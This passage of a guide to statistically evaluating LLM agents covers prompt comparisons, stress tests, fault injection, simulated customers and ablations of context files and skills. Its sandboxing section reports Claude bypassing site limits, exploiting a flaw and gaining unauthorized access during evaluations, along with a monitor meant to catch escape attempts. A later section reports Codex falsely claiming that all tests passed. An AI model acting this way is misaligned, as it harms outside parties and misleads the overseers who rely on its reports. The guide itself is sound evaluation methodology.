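This assumes that the shop wants to know how its system would do on requests beyond its test set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates that question from how well a system does on a fixed set of questions. For the fixed set, only the variation between trials counts, and the shop's interval would be about plus or minus 5 points. Treating the 200 results as independent is therefore wrong for both purposes, though it happens to give nearly the right interval for the fixed set.

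### Comparing two prompts on the same tasks

Now suppose the shop runs an old and a new prompt once each on the same 100 tasks. The new prompt fixes 12 tasks that used to fail and breaks 5 that used to pass. The other 83 results don't change, so they don't show which prompt is better.

If the prompts were equally good, each of the 17 changed tasks would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The sign test calculates how often 17 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5, in either direction:

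p = 2 × [C(17,0) + C(17,1) + … + C(17,5)] / 2¹⁷ = 18,804 / 131,072 ≈ 0.14

Such a split would occur by luck in about one comparison in seven (0.14), which misses the conventional threshold of 0.05. A split of 13 to 4 would just meet it, at 0.049. For pass-or-fail results, this test is also called McNemar's exact test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) mentions a less cautious variant for small counts, the mid-p test, which gives about 0.10 for the first split.

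A p-value of 0.14 doesn't show that the prompts are equally good. The best estimate is still a gain of 7 points, with an interval from about −1 to +15. The shop could reasonably keep the new prompt if it costs nothing extra and none of the five broken tasks involves paying the wrong person. Many of the 17 changes may have nothing to do with the prompt, since Liu and Han saw 13% of results on hard tasks change when they reran an unchanged setup.

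Running each prompt several times helps to tell a real difference from chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives how far apart two typical models must score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be statistically significant.

| Method | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one trial per task | 11 points |
| Task-by-task comparison, one trial | 8 points |
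| Task-by-task comparison, averaged over many trials | 2–4 points |

Repeated trials did little to make the single score above more certain because most of the remaining uncertainty came from the choice of tasks. Comparing two versions task by task cancels out much of that uncertainty, since a hard task is usually hard for both. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between trials typically caused most of the uncertainty that remained. Two prompts for the same model should be at least as similar as two models.

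The number of runs needed still rises steeply as the difference gets smaller. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that on their 500 tasks, with typical levels of variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement takes 2 runs of each version, compared with 9 for a 2-point improvement and 36 for a 1-point improvement. On 50 similar tasks, the 2-point and 1-point improvements would each take about ten times as many runs.

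Extra runs can also add little if most of the variation comes from another source. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) compared harnesses before and after models revised them, in 27 independent attempts. Evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more. By the study's estimate, even unlimited repeats might have lowered the smallest detectable gain only from 6.7 to 5.9 points, because results varied so much between attempts.

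### Repeated runs of computer-use agents

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) applied task-by-task tests to repeated runs on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop software. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

To find out why, they changed one condition at a time and compared three runs of each task under the changed condition with three under the original. McNemar's test counted the tasks that switched between passing all three runs and failing at least one. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test used the change in each task's number of passes, so a task that went from one pass to two also counted. The table shows the net number of tasks that became reliable, with an asterisk where McNemar's test gave p < 0.05.

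| Change | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic differences on the screen | −10 | −20* | −1 |
| Clearer instructions | +48* | +22* | +9 |
| Up to five retries with specific feedback | +68* | +34* | +100* |
| A plan drawn from earlier runs, added to the clearer instructions | +15 | −15* | +19* |

Kimi's result with clearer instructions shows why the second test is useful. Few additional tasks passed all three runs, but the number of passes per task rose significantly. In a separate experiment with three smaller models, removing randomness from the output made about 20 more tasks reliable for two of them and about 20 fewer for the third, so a developer can't assume that a repeatable agent will be reliable.

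The gain from clearer instructions comes partly from correcting the benchmark, because the researchers took the missing details from the scripts that graded the tasks. The feedback also relied on the grader, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. The study's four main tables contain 48 tests, of which two or three would reach p < 0.05 by chance if nothing had any effect. This casts more doubt on an isolated result, such as Claude's drop after cosmetic changes, than on the gains from feedback, which appeared in all three models.

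*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a tax study that ran each of 40 cases five times, names its four main comparisons in advance to guard against lucky results. It then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest of the four p-values to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails.

### Keeping the best of many prompts

Developers face the same problem when they try many prompts and keep the best, often without running a statistical test. Suppose ten prompts all have a true success rate of 80%, and a developer runs each on 50 tasks. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 88% on average, an apparent 8-point gain that is due to chance. Using the same 50 tasks for every prompt reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

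The prompt with the highest score is likely to be one that got lucky on the test tasks. This is known as the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from choosing the prompt by its score, so it applies even though the model isn't trained on those tasks.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much scores are inflated when the same items are used to choose the prompt. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of items. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other items when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. With 16 items, the validation scores of two published prompt optimizers also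 overstated the gains, by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2.

Developers can check whether a gain is real by measuring it on held-out tasks that played no part in choosing the prompt. Sometimes the gain disappears. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on checking clinical notes, describes prompts that gained 5 to 7 points on 20 consultations and nothing on 47 held-out ones. One of them had done better on 8 cases and worse on 3, a difference with a p-value of 0.23. In other cases the gain is real but smaller. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt selected with 24 tasks raised the average reward on 500 held-out tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24. A small set can also hide a difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 examples right but differed by 8 points on 120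 held-out ones.

The shop can follow the clinical study's procedure by measuring the current prompt on the held-out tasks before the search begins, running only the winning prompt on them at the end, and replacing the current prompt only if the winner does better. If the shop then revises the prompt based on the held-out results, it needs new held-out tasks, because the old ones have become part of the selection. Held-out results also have sampling error. Hu and Tang found that 64 held-out items removed the average bias, but single estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

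### Memory limits, timeouts and busy servers

None of these calculations corrects for running two versions under different conditions. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones (p < 0.01).

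Crashes were part of the cause. Under the strictest limits, the system shut down an agent's workspace if it exceeded its allowance even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% without limits. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level cut these errors to 2.1% without significantly changing the score, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose faster than the errors fell. The test had become easier because agents could now use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages.

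The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic also mentions time limits. Its engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but they didn't measure the effect of either. They advise being skeptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

The refund agent needs little memory, but it depends on the vendor's servers and a test version of the payment service. If the shop tests the old prompt on a quiet Sunday and the new one on a busy Monday, more trials will only make a false difference look more certain. The shop can avoid this by alternating trials of the two prompts and recording timeouts separately from wrong decisions. It shouldn't just delete the timeouts, because a prompt that slows the agent down may cause more of them for customers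 too.

### Whether early teams can ignore the statistics

Anthropic's reason for starting with 20 to 50 tasks was that early changes have large effects, though mature agents may need larger and harder sets. Sets of this size can distinguish large effects from chance. If a new prompt fixes six of 20 tasks and breaks none, the sign test gives p = 0.03. If it fixes 18 of 50 and breaks three, p is about 0.0015.

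A team can't assume its next change will make a large difference. Hu and Tang's experiments suggest that improvements quickly become rare. When the task was sorting questions by type, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction improved it. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites across their settings helped, and most made the instruction worse. A team with 16 test items could easily have kept several of the harmful rewrites, because their measured scores went up.

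Teams early in development can therefore skip formal tests while results are lopsided, provided they count how many tasks each change fixes and breaks. Fixing three tasks and breaking two is no evidence of progress at any stage. Large effects also don't make rare, expensive failures easier to detect. A first version of the refund agent that handles 20 different over-limit requests correctly could still be paying out on up to 14% of such requests.

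## Stress tests that change the wording, the tools and the conditions

Repeating the kettle task shows how often the refund agent succeeds when the customer always writes the same words and every tool works. In real use, customers phrase the same request in many ways, and the payment service sometimes goes down. In a stress test, the developer makes such changes on purpose. Some, such as a customer writing "smashed" instead of "broken", should leave the correct result unchanged. Others disrupt the work, and a sound agent should do no harm even if it can't finish the job.

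A stress test differs from a harder task. If a customer returns three items from two orders, one of them past the 30-day limit, the right result changes and takes more work to reach, so a failure may only mean that the agent lacks the ability. A stress test also differs from an attack, in which someone keeps trying new inputs to find one that makes the agent misbehave.

### Comparing two runs when nobody knows the right answer

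Many stress tests don't need an answer key, because a tester who doesn't know the right result for either of two inputs may still know how the results should be related. Software engineers call this relationship a metamorphic relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 proposal by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu, and uses squaring as an example. Someone who can't work out the square of a long number still knows that its negative must have the same square.

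*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) writes such a relation as a rule with two parts:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Metamorphic testing specifies how a program's outputs must be related when its inputs are related in a given way. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym that carries the same feeling shouldn't change the label.

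*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a set of stress tests for agents that use tools, compares the final states that two requests produce. For an agent, comparing the text of the replies would be too strict. Two wordings of the kettle request should each leave one refund of 64 dollars in the database, whatever the agent says and whichever tool it calls first. The relation can also require a particular change, so if the test database lists the kettle at 74 dollars, the refund should go up by 10 dollars.

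This lets the shop use old customer messages that nobody has labeled. It can have a language model reword a thousand of them, run the agent on both versions of each, and read only the pairs where the agent paid in response to one version and not the other.

An agent that refuses everyone will give the same result for both wordings, so agreement doesn't prove that the result is right. Results can also differ by chance. If an agent passes a task 80% of the time, two runs of the identical message will differ in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The shop therefore has to run the original message twice as well, and attribute to the wording only the disagreement beyond what those identical runs show.

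### Rewording a request without changing it

Gupta's list includes most of the rewordings a developer would want to try. Here are some of them applied to the kettle request.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | "The kettle from order 4471 turned up smashed." |
| Different order | "I'd like my money back. The kettle came broken. It's order 4471." |
| Irrelevant detail | She adds that the kettle was a present for her sister |
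| Correction | "It's order 4417, sorry, 4471." |
| Date format | "It came last Tuesday" instead of the date |

A language model can produce many rewordings of a customer's message, but some will change the meaning. "The kettle broke" is close to "the kettle arrived broken", but it could also describe an accident in the customer's kitchen, which the shop may not cover. "Last Tuesday" refers to the right day only if the test clock is set correctly. To catch such errors, a developer can show only the rewording to someone who knows the policy and ask what the agent should do. If the answer differs from the one for the original message, the developer discards the rewording or saves it as a separate task.

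Developers can also reword their own instructions, for example by turning the refund rules from a paragraph into a numbered list. This tests whether the system prompt works because of its content or because of lucky phrasing. It helps to keep this test separate from tests of the customer's wording, because the shop controls its own prompt and can keep the version that works.

### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

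Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's results to change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing the task. By 2024 many researchers regarded it as a basic weakness of language models. Several groups, including Sclar and colleagues (2023), reported that changing the prompt template could change how models ranked on a benchmark. *POSIX* (2024), which proposed an index of sensitivity, criticized standard benchmarks for ignoring the problem and announcements of new models for often failing to mention it.

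In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replied that much of the measured sensitivity came from the scoring. They had GPT-4o write 12 templates that varied the wording of the instructions and the format of the answers, and ran seven models on six benchmarks. The usual scoring method for multiple-choice questions picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without reading a written answer. Other methods look for an answer in an expected form and miss correct answers phrased differently.

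With the usual scoring, the model Gemma-2 got between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the prompt template. Guessing among four options would give about 25%. When an LLM judge compared the model's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point.

The table shows how consistent the models' ranking was from one template to another, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. For the last column, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates.

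| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, rule-based scoring | Ranking agreement, LLM judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The MATH row supports Hua and colleagues' explanation. Its rule-based scorer can recognize equal expressions written differently, and it gave rankings as stable as the LLM judge's. Developers can therefore avoid the problem without an LLM judge if their grader accepts every correct form of an answer.

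The last column is less reassuring, though Hua and colleagues present it as evidence of stability. On GPQA Diamond, the models answered almost half the questions correctly under some templates and wrongly under others. Across all six benchmarks, the figure was 27%. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes. Average scores stayed steady because the gains and losses from changing templates roughly cancelled out.

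That is acceptable for someone comparing models on a benchmark, but not for a shop, because a customer whose wording fails gets no benefit when another customer's wording works. The experiments also used single questions and models from 2025 or earlier. In more recent tests, Rabanser and colleagues still found that rewording the instructions lowered some models' accuracy. The test is therefore still necessary for newer models, however much of the old findings came from scoring.

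### Making the tools fail

Fault injection means making a component fail on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. Gupta borrowed the approach from chaos engineering, which grew out of Netflix's practice of deliberately causing failures in its own service. To test an agent this way, the developer usually puts a small program between the harness and the tools. The program passes most calls through and delays, blocks or alters the others.

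| Fault | What happens in the refund agent's test | Safe behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | `look_up_order` doesn't answer | Try again, then hand over |
| Rate limit | The payment service asks the agent to wait | Wait and try again |
| Partial reply | The order arrives without a delivery date | Look it up again or hand over; don't guess |
| Renamed or reordered fields | `delivered_on` becomes `arrival_date` | Same refund as before |
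| Stale data | The order record predates a refund that staff issued this morning | No second refund |
| Lost confirmation | The refund goes through, but the reply never arrives | Check for an existing refund before paying |

Some of these faults test the shop's software as well as the model. An agent that sees only the stale record can't detect the morning's refund, so the refund tool needs to check for it. The lost confirmation could cause a double payment even if the model makes no mistake, because the shop's harness automatically retries a failed call once.

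How long a fault lasts matters as much as its type. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transient faults, which go away by themselves, intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts, and permanent faults, which last until someone repairs the tool. An agent should retry after a transient fault, but retrying wastes time when the fault is permanent.

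*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that the same fault rate per step affects long tasks more than short ones. If 17.5% of calls fail, a task with two calls has a 32% chance of meeting at least one fault, and a task with five has a 62% chance. The study fixes the random seeds that determine when faults occur, so that it can compare agents under matched conditions. It tests wrong but plausible tool outputs separately, because they don't raise an error. For example, if the order tool wrongly gave the kettle's price as 46 dollars, the reply would still look normal.

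### ReliabilityBench

Gupta's experiment put repetition, rewording and faults together. Its central measure, the reliability surface, is a function of three quantities:

R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of pass^k, with requests reworded at level ε and tools failing at level λ

The parameter ε controls how much the request changes, and λ controls how often tool calls fail. At ε = 0 the request is unchanged. At 0.1 it has synonyms, other date formats or a different order, and at 0.2 it may also have irrelevant details, corrections or a full paraphrase. At λ = 0.2, 17.5% of tool calls fail. A quarter of those faults are timeouts, a quarter are rate limits, and the rest are partial replies, changed formats and stale data.

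The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and code checks the final state of each. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o as ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls, and as Reflexion agents, which also review their failures. Gupta ran each combination twice, for a total of 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs tested one type of fault at a time.

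With Gemini, rewording lowered the number of passing runs from 155 to 141 of 160 (96.9% to 88.1%). The grader checked the state and ignored the reply, so the wording of the answers can't explain the drop. GPT-4o ended at 88.8% and cost 82 times as much. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 errors, and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta suggests that reviewing failures can make results worse.

These results come from a small experiment. Each task contributed 8 of the 160 runs, so two tasks that stopped working could explain all 14 lost passes. Gupta concludes that rate limits lower the pass rate most, but the difference between 93.75% with rate limits and 96.25% with mixed faults is only two runs out of 80.

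Two values on the published surface are also inconsistent with the size of the experiment. Gupta gives R as 96.88% with no stress and 84.0% with the strongest rewording and faults combined, but with 20 tasks, two agents and two trials, every value must be a multiple of 2.5%. Gupta also advises developers to expect 70% to 80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, though the experiment includes no production data. The surface is still useful for planning tests because it makes developers look at combinations of stresses, but its numbers are weak grounds for predicting how another agent will perform.

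### Why fault studies disagree

Iannillo and colleagues found far more damage. To get a realistic mix of faults, they collected issue reports and code discussions from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model classified 57,240 of these discussions, and two researchers labeled 117 by hand to check its classifications. The mix was 71% explicit errors, 19% wrong or malformed results with no error message, and 10% delays or missing replies. More than nine in ten faults were permanent.

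The researchers then ran 25 tasks with two sizes of one open model, gpt-oss, in three harnesses. Under faults, the average task-completion score from an LLM judge fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but 88% to 97% of runs still finished normally, depending on the harness and the model. A team that monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the decline. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one (p = 0.96). The choice of harness seemed to matter more than model size, but the evidence is only suggestive.

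The 60% drop that Iannillo and colleagues found is much larger than the losses Rabanser and colleagues found when tools failed, mainly because the tests exposed agents to different faults. Rabanser and colleagues' test software retried faulty calls before the agent saw an error. Gupta's faults reached the agent but often went away on a second attempt. Most of Iannillo and colleagues' faults persisted, and no agent can complete a task if the only suitable tool never works. Part of their drop therefore reflects lost tools rather than bad decisions. They call their mix of faults a stress profile because people report lasting faults more often than brief ones.

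Two of their controls would also help the shop. They ran every task through the fault-injecting program with all faults switched off, to check that the program itself didn't affect the results. They also recorded whether a fault actually occurred. In 12% of the runs meant to include faults, none occurred, often because the agent answered without using a tool. Excluding those runs increased the measured drop from 60% to 67%.

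### Simulated customers

A reworded message tests only the start of a conversation. To test the rest, developers have a second language model play the customer, as τ-bench does. The second model gets a goal, some facts and instructions on how to behave, and the agent sees only its messages.

| Customer | Instructions to the simulator | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Say only that something arrived broken; give the order number if asked | One refund of 64 dollars |
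| Changes her mind | Ask for a refund, then a replacement, then a refund after all | One refund of 64 dollars |
| Pushes against policy | Demand 140 dollars for the coat and insist that a colleague promised it | No refund; the case goes to a person |

Such simulators tend to be easier for agents to deal with than people are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, with a success rate of up to 77.8%.

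A possible reason is that the simulated customers in the transcripts wrote differently from people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulators were also less likely to accuse the agent of anything. They tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers right away, where a person might just ask for help with a return, so these tests do little to check whether an agent can ask for missing information.

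Using a stronger model as the simulator doesn't reliably make the simulated customer more realistic, and neither does a better description of real customers. When Zhou and colleagues added their findings to the prompt of a GPT-5-mini simulator, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. With four models trained specifically to imitate users, the agent succeeded less often than it did with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the role, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the simulated customer is realistic.

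*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the customer. If the shop changed its simulator between two versions of the refund agent, it could mistake that difference for progress. Simulators overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't correct the results. They were least accurate at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

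The people in these studies were also playing a role, and someone paid to complain about an imaginary kettle may be more patient than a customer who has lost $64. Zhou and colleagues' advice is still practical. Developers can use simulators for broad comparisons, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the same version still performs best. They should also stop the simulator from revealing everything in its first message.

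Some customers will be hostile and may falsely claim that staff promised them something, or paste in text that looks like an instruction from the shop. An agent can also encounter such text in a web page or document it reads. A fixed set of these inputs can catch known weaknesses, but passing it is weak evidence that the agent can withstand an attacker who adapts. A refund limit enforced in code protects the shop even against inputs that nobody thought to test.

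### A small grid for the refund agent

Suppose the shop tests the kettle task with three wordings and three conditions, and runs each combination five times, for 45 trials. The plain wording gives the facts in one sentence. The short one is "kettle broke on arrival 4471 refund pls". The long one includes a story about the customer's sister and gives the order number as 4417 before correcting it to 4471.

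In one condition, nothing fails. In another, `look_up_order` fails twice and then works, because the harness would handle a single failure itself and the model would never see an error. A trial in either condition passes if the database ends up with exactly one refund of $64 for order 4471. In the last condition, the payment service is down throughout, so a trial passes if the agent does not announce a refund and hands the case to a person.

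| Wording | Nothing fails | Lookup fails twice | Payments down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 12 of 15 |
| Short | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 10 of 15 |
| Long | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| Total | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 30 of 45 |

The clearest difference is in the column totals, where the agent passed 14 of 15 trials when nothing failed and 5 of 15 when payments were down. If the outage had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.002). The shop should read the ten failed transcripts from the payment outage first, because earlier transcripts showed that the agent sometimes announces a refund after the confirming call has failed.

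The row totals are much less certain. The difference between 12 passes for the plain message and 8 for the long one has a p-value of about 0.25. The result in a single cell is even less certain, since an agent with a true success rate of 80% would pass all five trials a third of the time.

A weak cell can still be a good place to look for a cause. The agent passed only 2 of 5 runs when it received the long message and the lookup failed. If the transcripts show that it retried with order 4417, the number the customer had corrected, the shop has found a specific fault that would have been hard to find by testing the long message or the failed lookup alone. The shop can then run that combination another 20 times.

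The overall pass rate of 67% can't be used as a forecast, because payments were down in a third of the trials, which is more often than at any real shop. To predict the pass rate in real use, the shop would have to weight each column by how often that condition occurs.

Grids also grow quickly. The same design for 20 tasks would take 900 trials. The shop could limit the full grid to a few tasks where mistakes cost money, and test the others with a single rewording or a single fault.

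### Keeping the tests away from real systems

A stress test puts an agent in unusual situations, where it may behave unexpectedly. If the refund agent's tools are still connected to the live payment service, a failed trial can send real money to a customer.

Developers with far more experience than the shop have had trouble with this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetched web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)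 reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip that began, "I may have information regarding this case."

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Telling a model that it is in a test doesn't isolate it from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment connected to the open internet. Anthropic's first search for such cases, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the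 four, and the company later scanned roughly 481 million.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an additional safeguard, a program that watches for a model trying to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The program blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The refund agent needs simpler protection. The shop can give the test harness a copy of the database, invented customers, and a password that works only on the payment company's test service. It can block all other network connections and, before each round of tests, confirm that an attempt to reach an outside website from inside the environment fails. The test service must also be able to fail in the ways the real one does, such as by responding late, out of order, or not at all. Otherwise, the tests won't show how the agent handles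 a payment outage.

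## Whether an instruction, context file or skill helps at all

When a stress test exposes a fault, developers often add something like a line in the system prompt, a page in the context file or a new skill. The agent may then do better for unrelated reasons, and the new text may cause problems elsewhere. It is therefore a hypothesis that the agent works better with the addition than without it.

### Ablation and the length-matched control

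An ablation tests this hypothesis by removing the part. The developer runs each task several times with the part and several times without it, using the same model and harness, and compares the results task by task. To test its damaged-parcel skill, the shop would run its damaged-parcel tasks with the skill installed, then delete the skill's folder and run them again.

A difference between these two versions doesn't show that the skill's advice caused it. The skill also makes the prompt longer, and extra length alone can change how well a model works. A careful ablation therefore includes a third version, in which irrelevant text of the same length replaces the part. For the shop, this could be a skill on gift wrapping. The three pass rates separate the effect of length from the effect of content:

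total effect = with the skill − without it

length effect = with the irrelevant skill − without any skill

content effect = with the skill − with the irrelevant skill

The length and content effects add up to the total effect. Suppose the agent passes 80% of trials without a skill, 84% with the damaged-parcel skill and 76% with the gift-wrapping skill. The total effect is +4 points, with −4 from length and +8 from content. The advice helps, so the shop should try a shorter version.

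The tasks also have to test what the instruction, context file or skill is for, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out about context files. Even an excellent skill for handling damaged parcels would show no effect if all the test tasks were about late returns. Transcripts showing that the agent read and followed a file don't prove that the file helped, because an agent can follow useless advice.

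### Context files for coding agents

Most of the controlled studies tested coding agents, so the shop can borrow their methods more safely than their results. A coding agent's context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sits in a project's main folder and typically describes the project's layout, build and test commands, and house style. Model vendors recommend such files, and more than 60,000 public projects have one.

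Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agent and model pairings on 438 Python tasks. Of these, 300 came from well-known projects without context files, and 138 came from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted each task once per condition.

| Context file | Tasks | Average change in success rate | p | Change in cost |
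|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 300 | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Written by a model | 138 | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by the project's developers | 138 | +2.4% | 0.21 | up to +19% |

The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned the package tool uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. Overviews of the project's layout, which vendors recommend, didn't help the agents reach the relevant files sooner.

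A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean the study was too small. An equivalence test addresses this by checking whether the whole confidence interval lies within a chosen margin around zero. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used one on 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, with three trials per task.

| Context | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
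| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole context file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Files the agent could look up | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The intervals for the differences lay within 10 points for Claude Code and within 15 for Codex. These bounds are weaker than they look, because Khatri calculated them with a bootstrap over 15 and 17 tasks, a method that Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo advise against for such small sets. Khatri also estimates that the study had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point effect, and that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

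Khatri read the near misses, the runs that failed only a few tests. In one, the code should have renewed a login token in advance, but the agent wrote it to retry after a failure. Others had a wrongly connected check or a bug in an otherwise complete feature. No fact in a context file would have fixed these. When Khatri reran two of the tasks with and without the file, adding the file never turned a failure into a success.

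The evidence conflicts on whether context files save running time and tokens. Lulla and colleagues found that they could, according to a summary in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026). Khatri suggests that results differ because each study used a different agent, and a task that is informative for one agent may be too easy or too hard for another. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gloaguen and colleagues tested both Claude Code and Codex.

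The content of the file probably matters too. One file in Khatri's study included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about a quarter faster. These differences come from five tasks and aren't statistically significant, but they show how a file could save work rather than add it, as an instruction to test more would.

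A context file can also do serious harm. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file and checked their work with hidden tests. Three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points, but Codex's fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Codex scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so length wasn't the cause.

Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One called for idempotency keys, which let a service recognize a repeated request, and the other called for doing exactly what the task asked. Codex followed the first and added a requirement that the tasks didn't include. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that all tests had passed. Its own tests had, but fewer than half of the hidden tests had. Dhuri ran each condition only once and acknowledges that the hidden tests reflect one reading of the conflict.

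### Studies of skills

A skill's folder contains a file of instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts, templates or examples. Public collections contain around two million skills.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software work. For each skill, a model wrote ten tasks based on what the skill was meant to teach. Four combinations of agent and model then attempted every task once with the skill and once without, which gave 3,920 pairs of runs. The agents passed 76.6% of checks without the skills and 76.9% with them. Because each task was based on the skill being tested, irrelevant tasks can't explain why the gain was so small.

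Four skills had a significant benefit, two caused significant harm, and 92 had no significant effect. At a threshold of 0.05, about five of 98 skills with no real effect would appear significant by chance, so some of these six results may be flukes. The two largest effects are probably real, because they were in the same direction in all four combinations.

One of them, a gain of 17.7 points, came from a skill on Viper, a library for managing a program's settings. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, as the tasks expected, compared with 20 of 40 without the skill. The other was a 17-point loss from a skill on asynchronous programming in Python.

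The transcripts also show how advice can hurt even when it is relevant. One task asked for files in a folder called `ci/`. Without a skill, the agent put them there and passed all 16 checks. With a skill that contained a template for almost the same job, it copied the template, including its folder name, and failed 14 of the 16.

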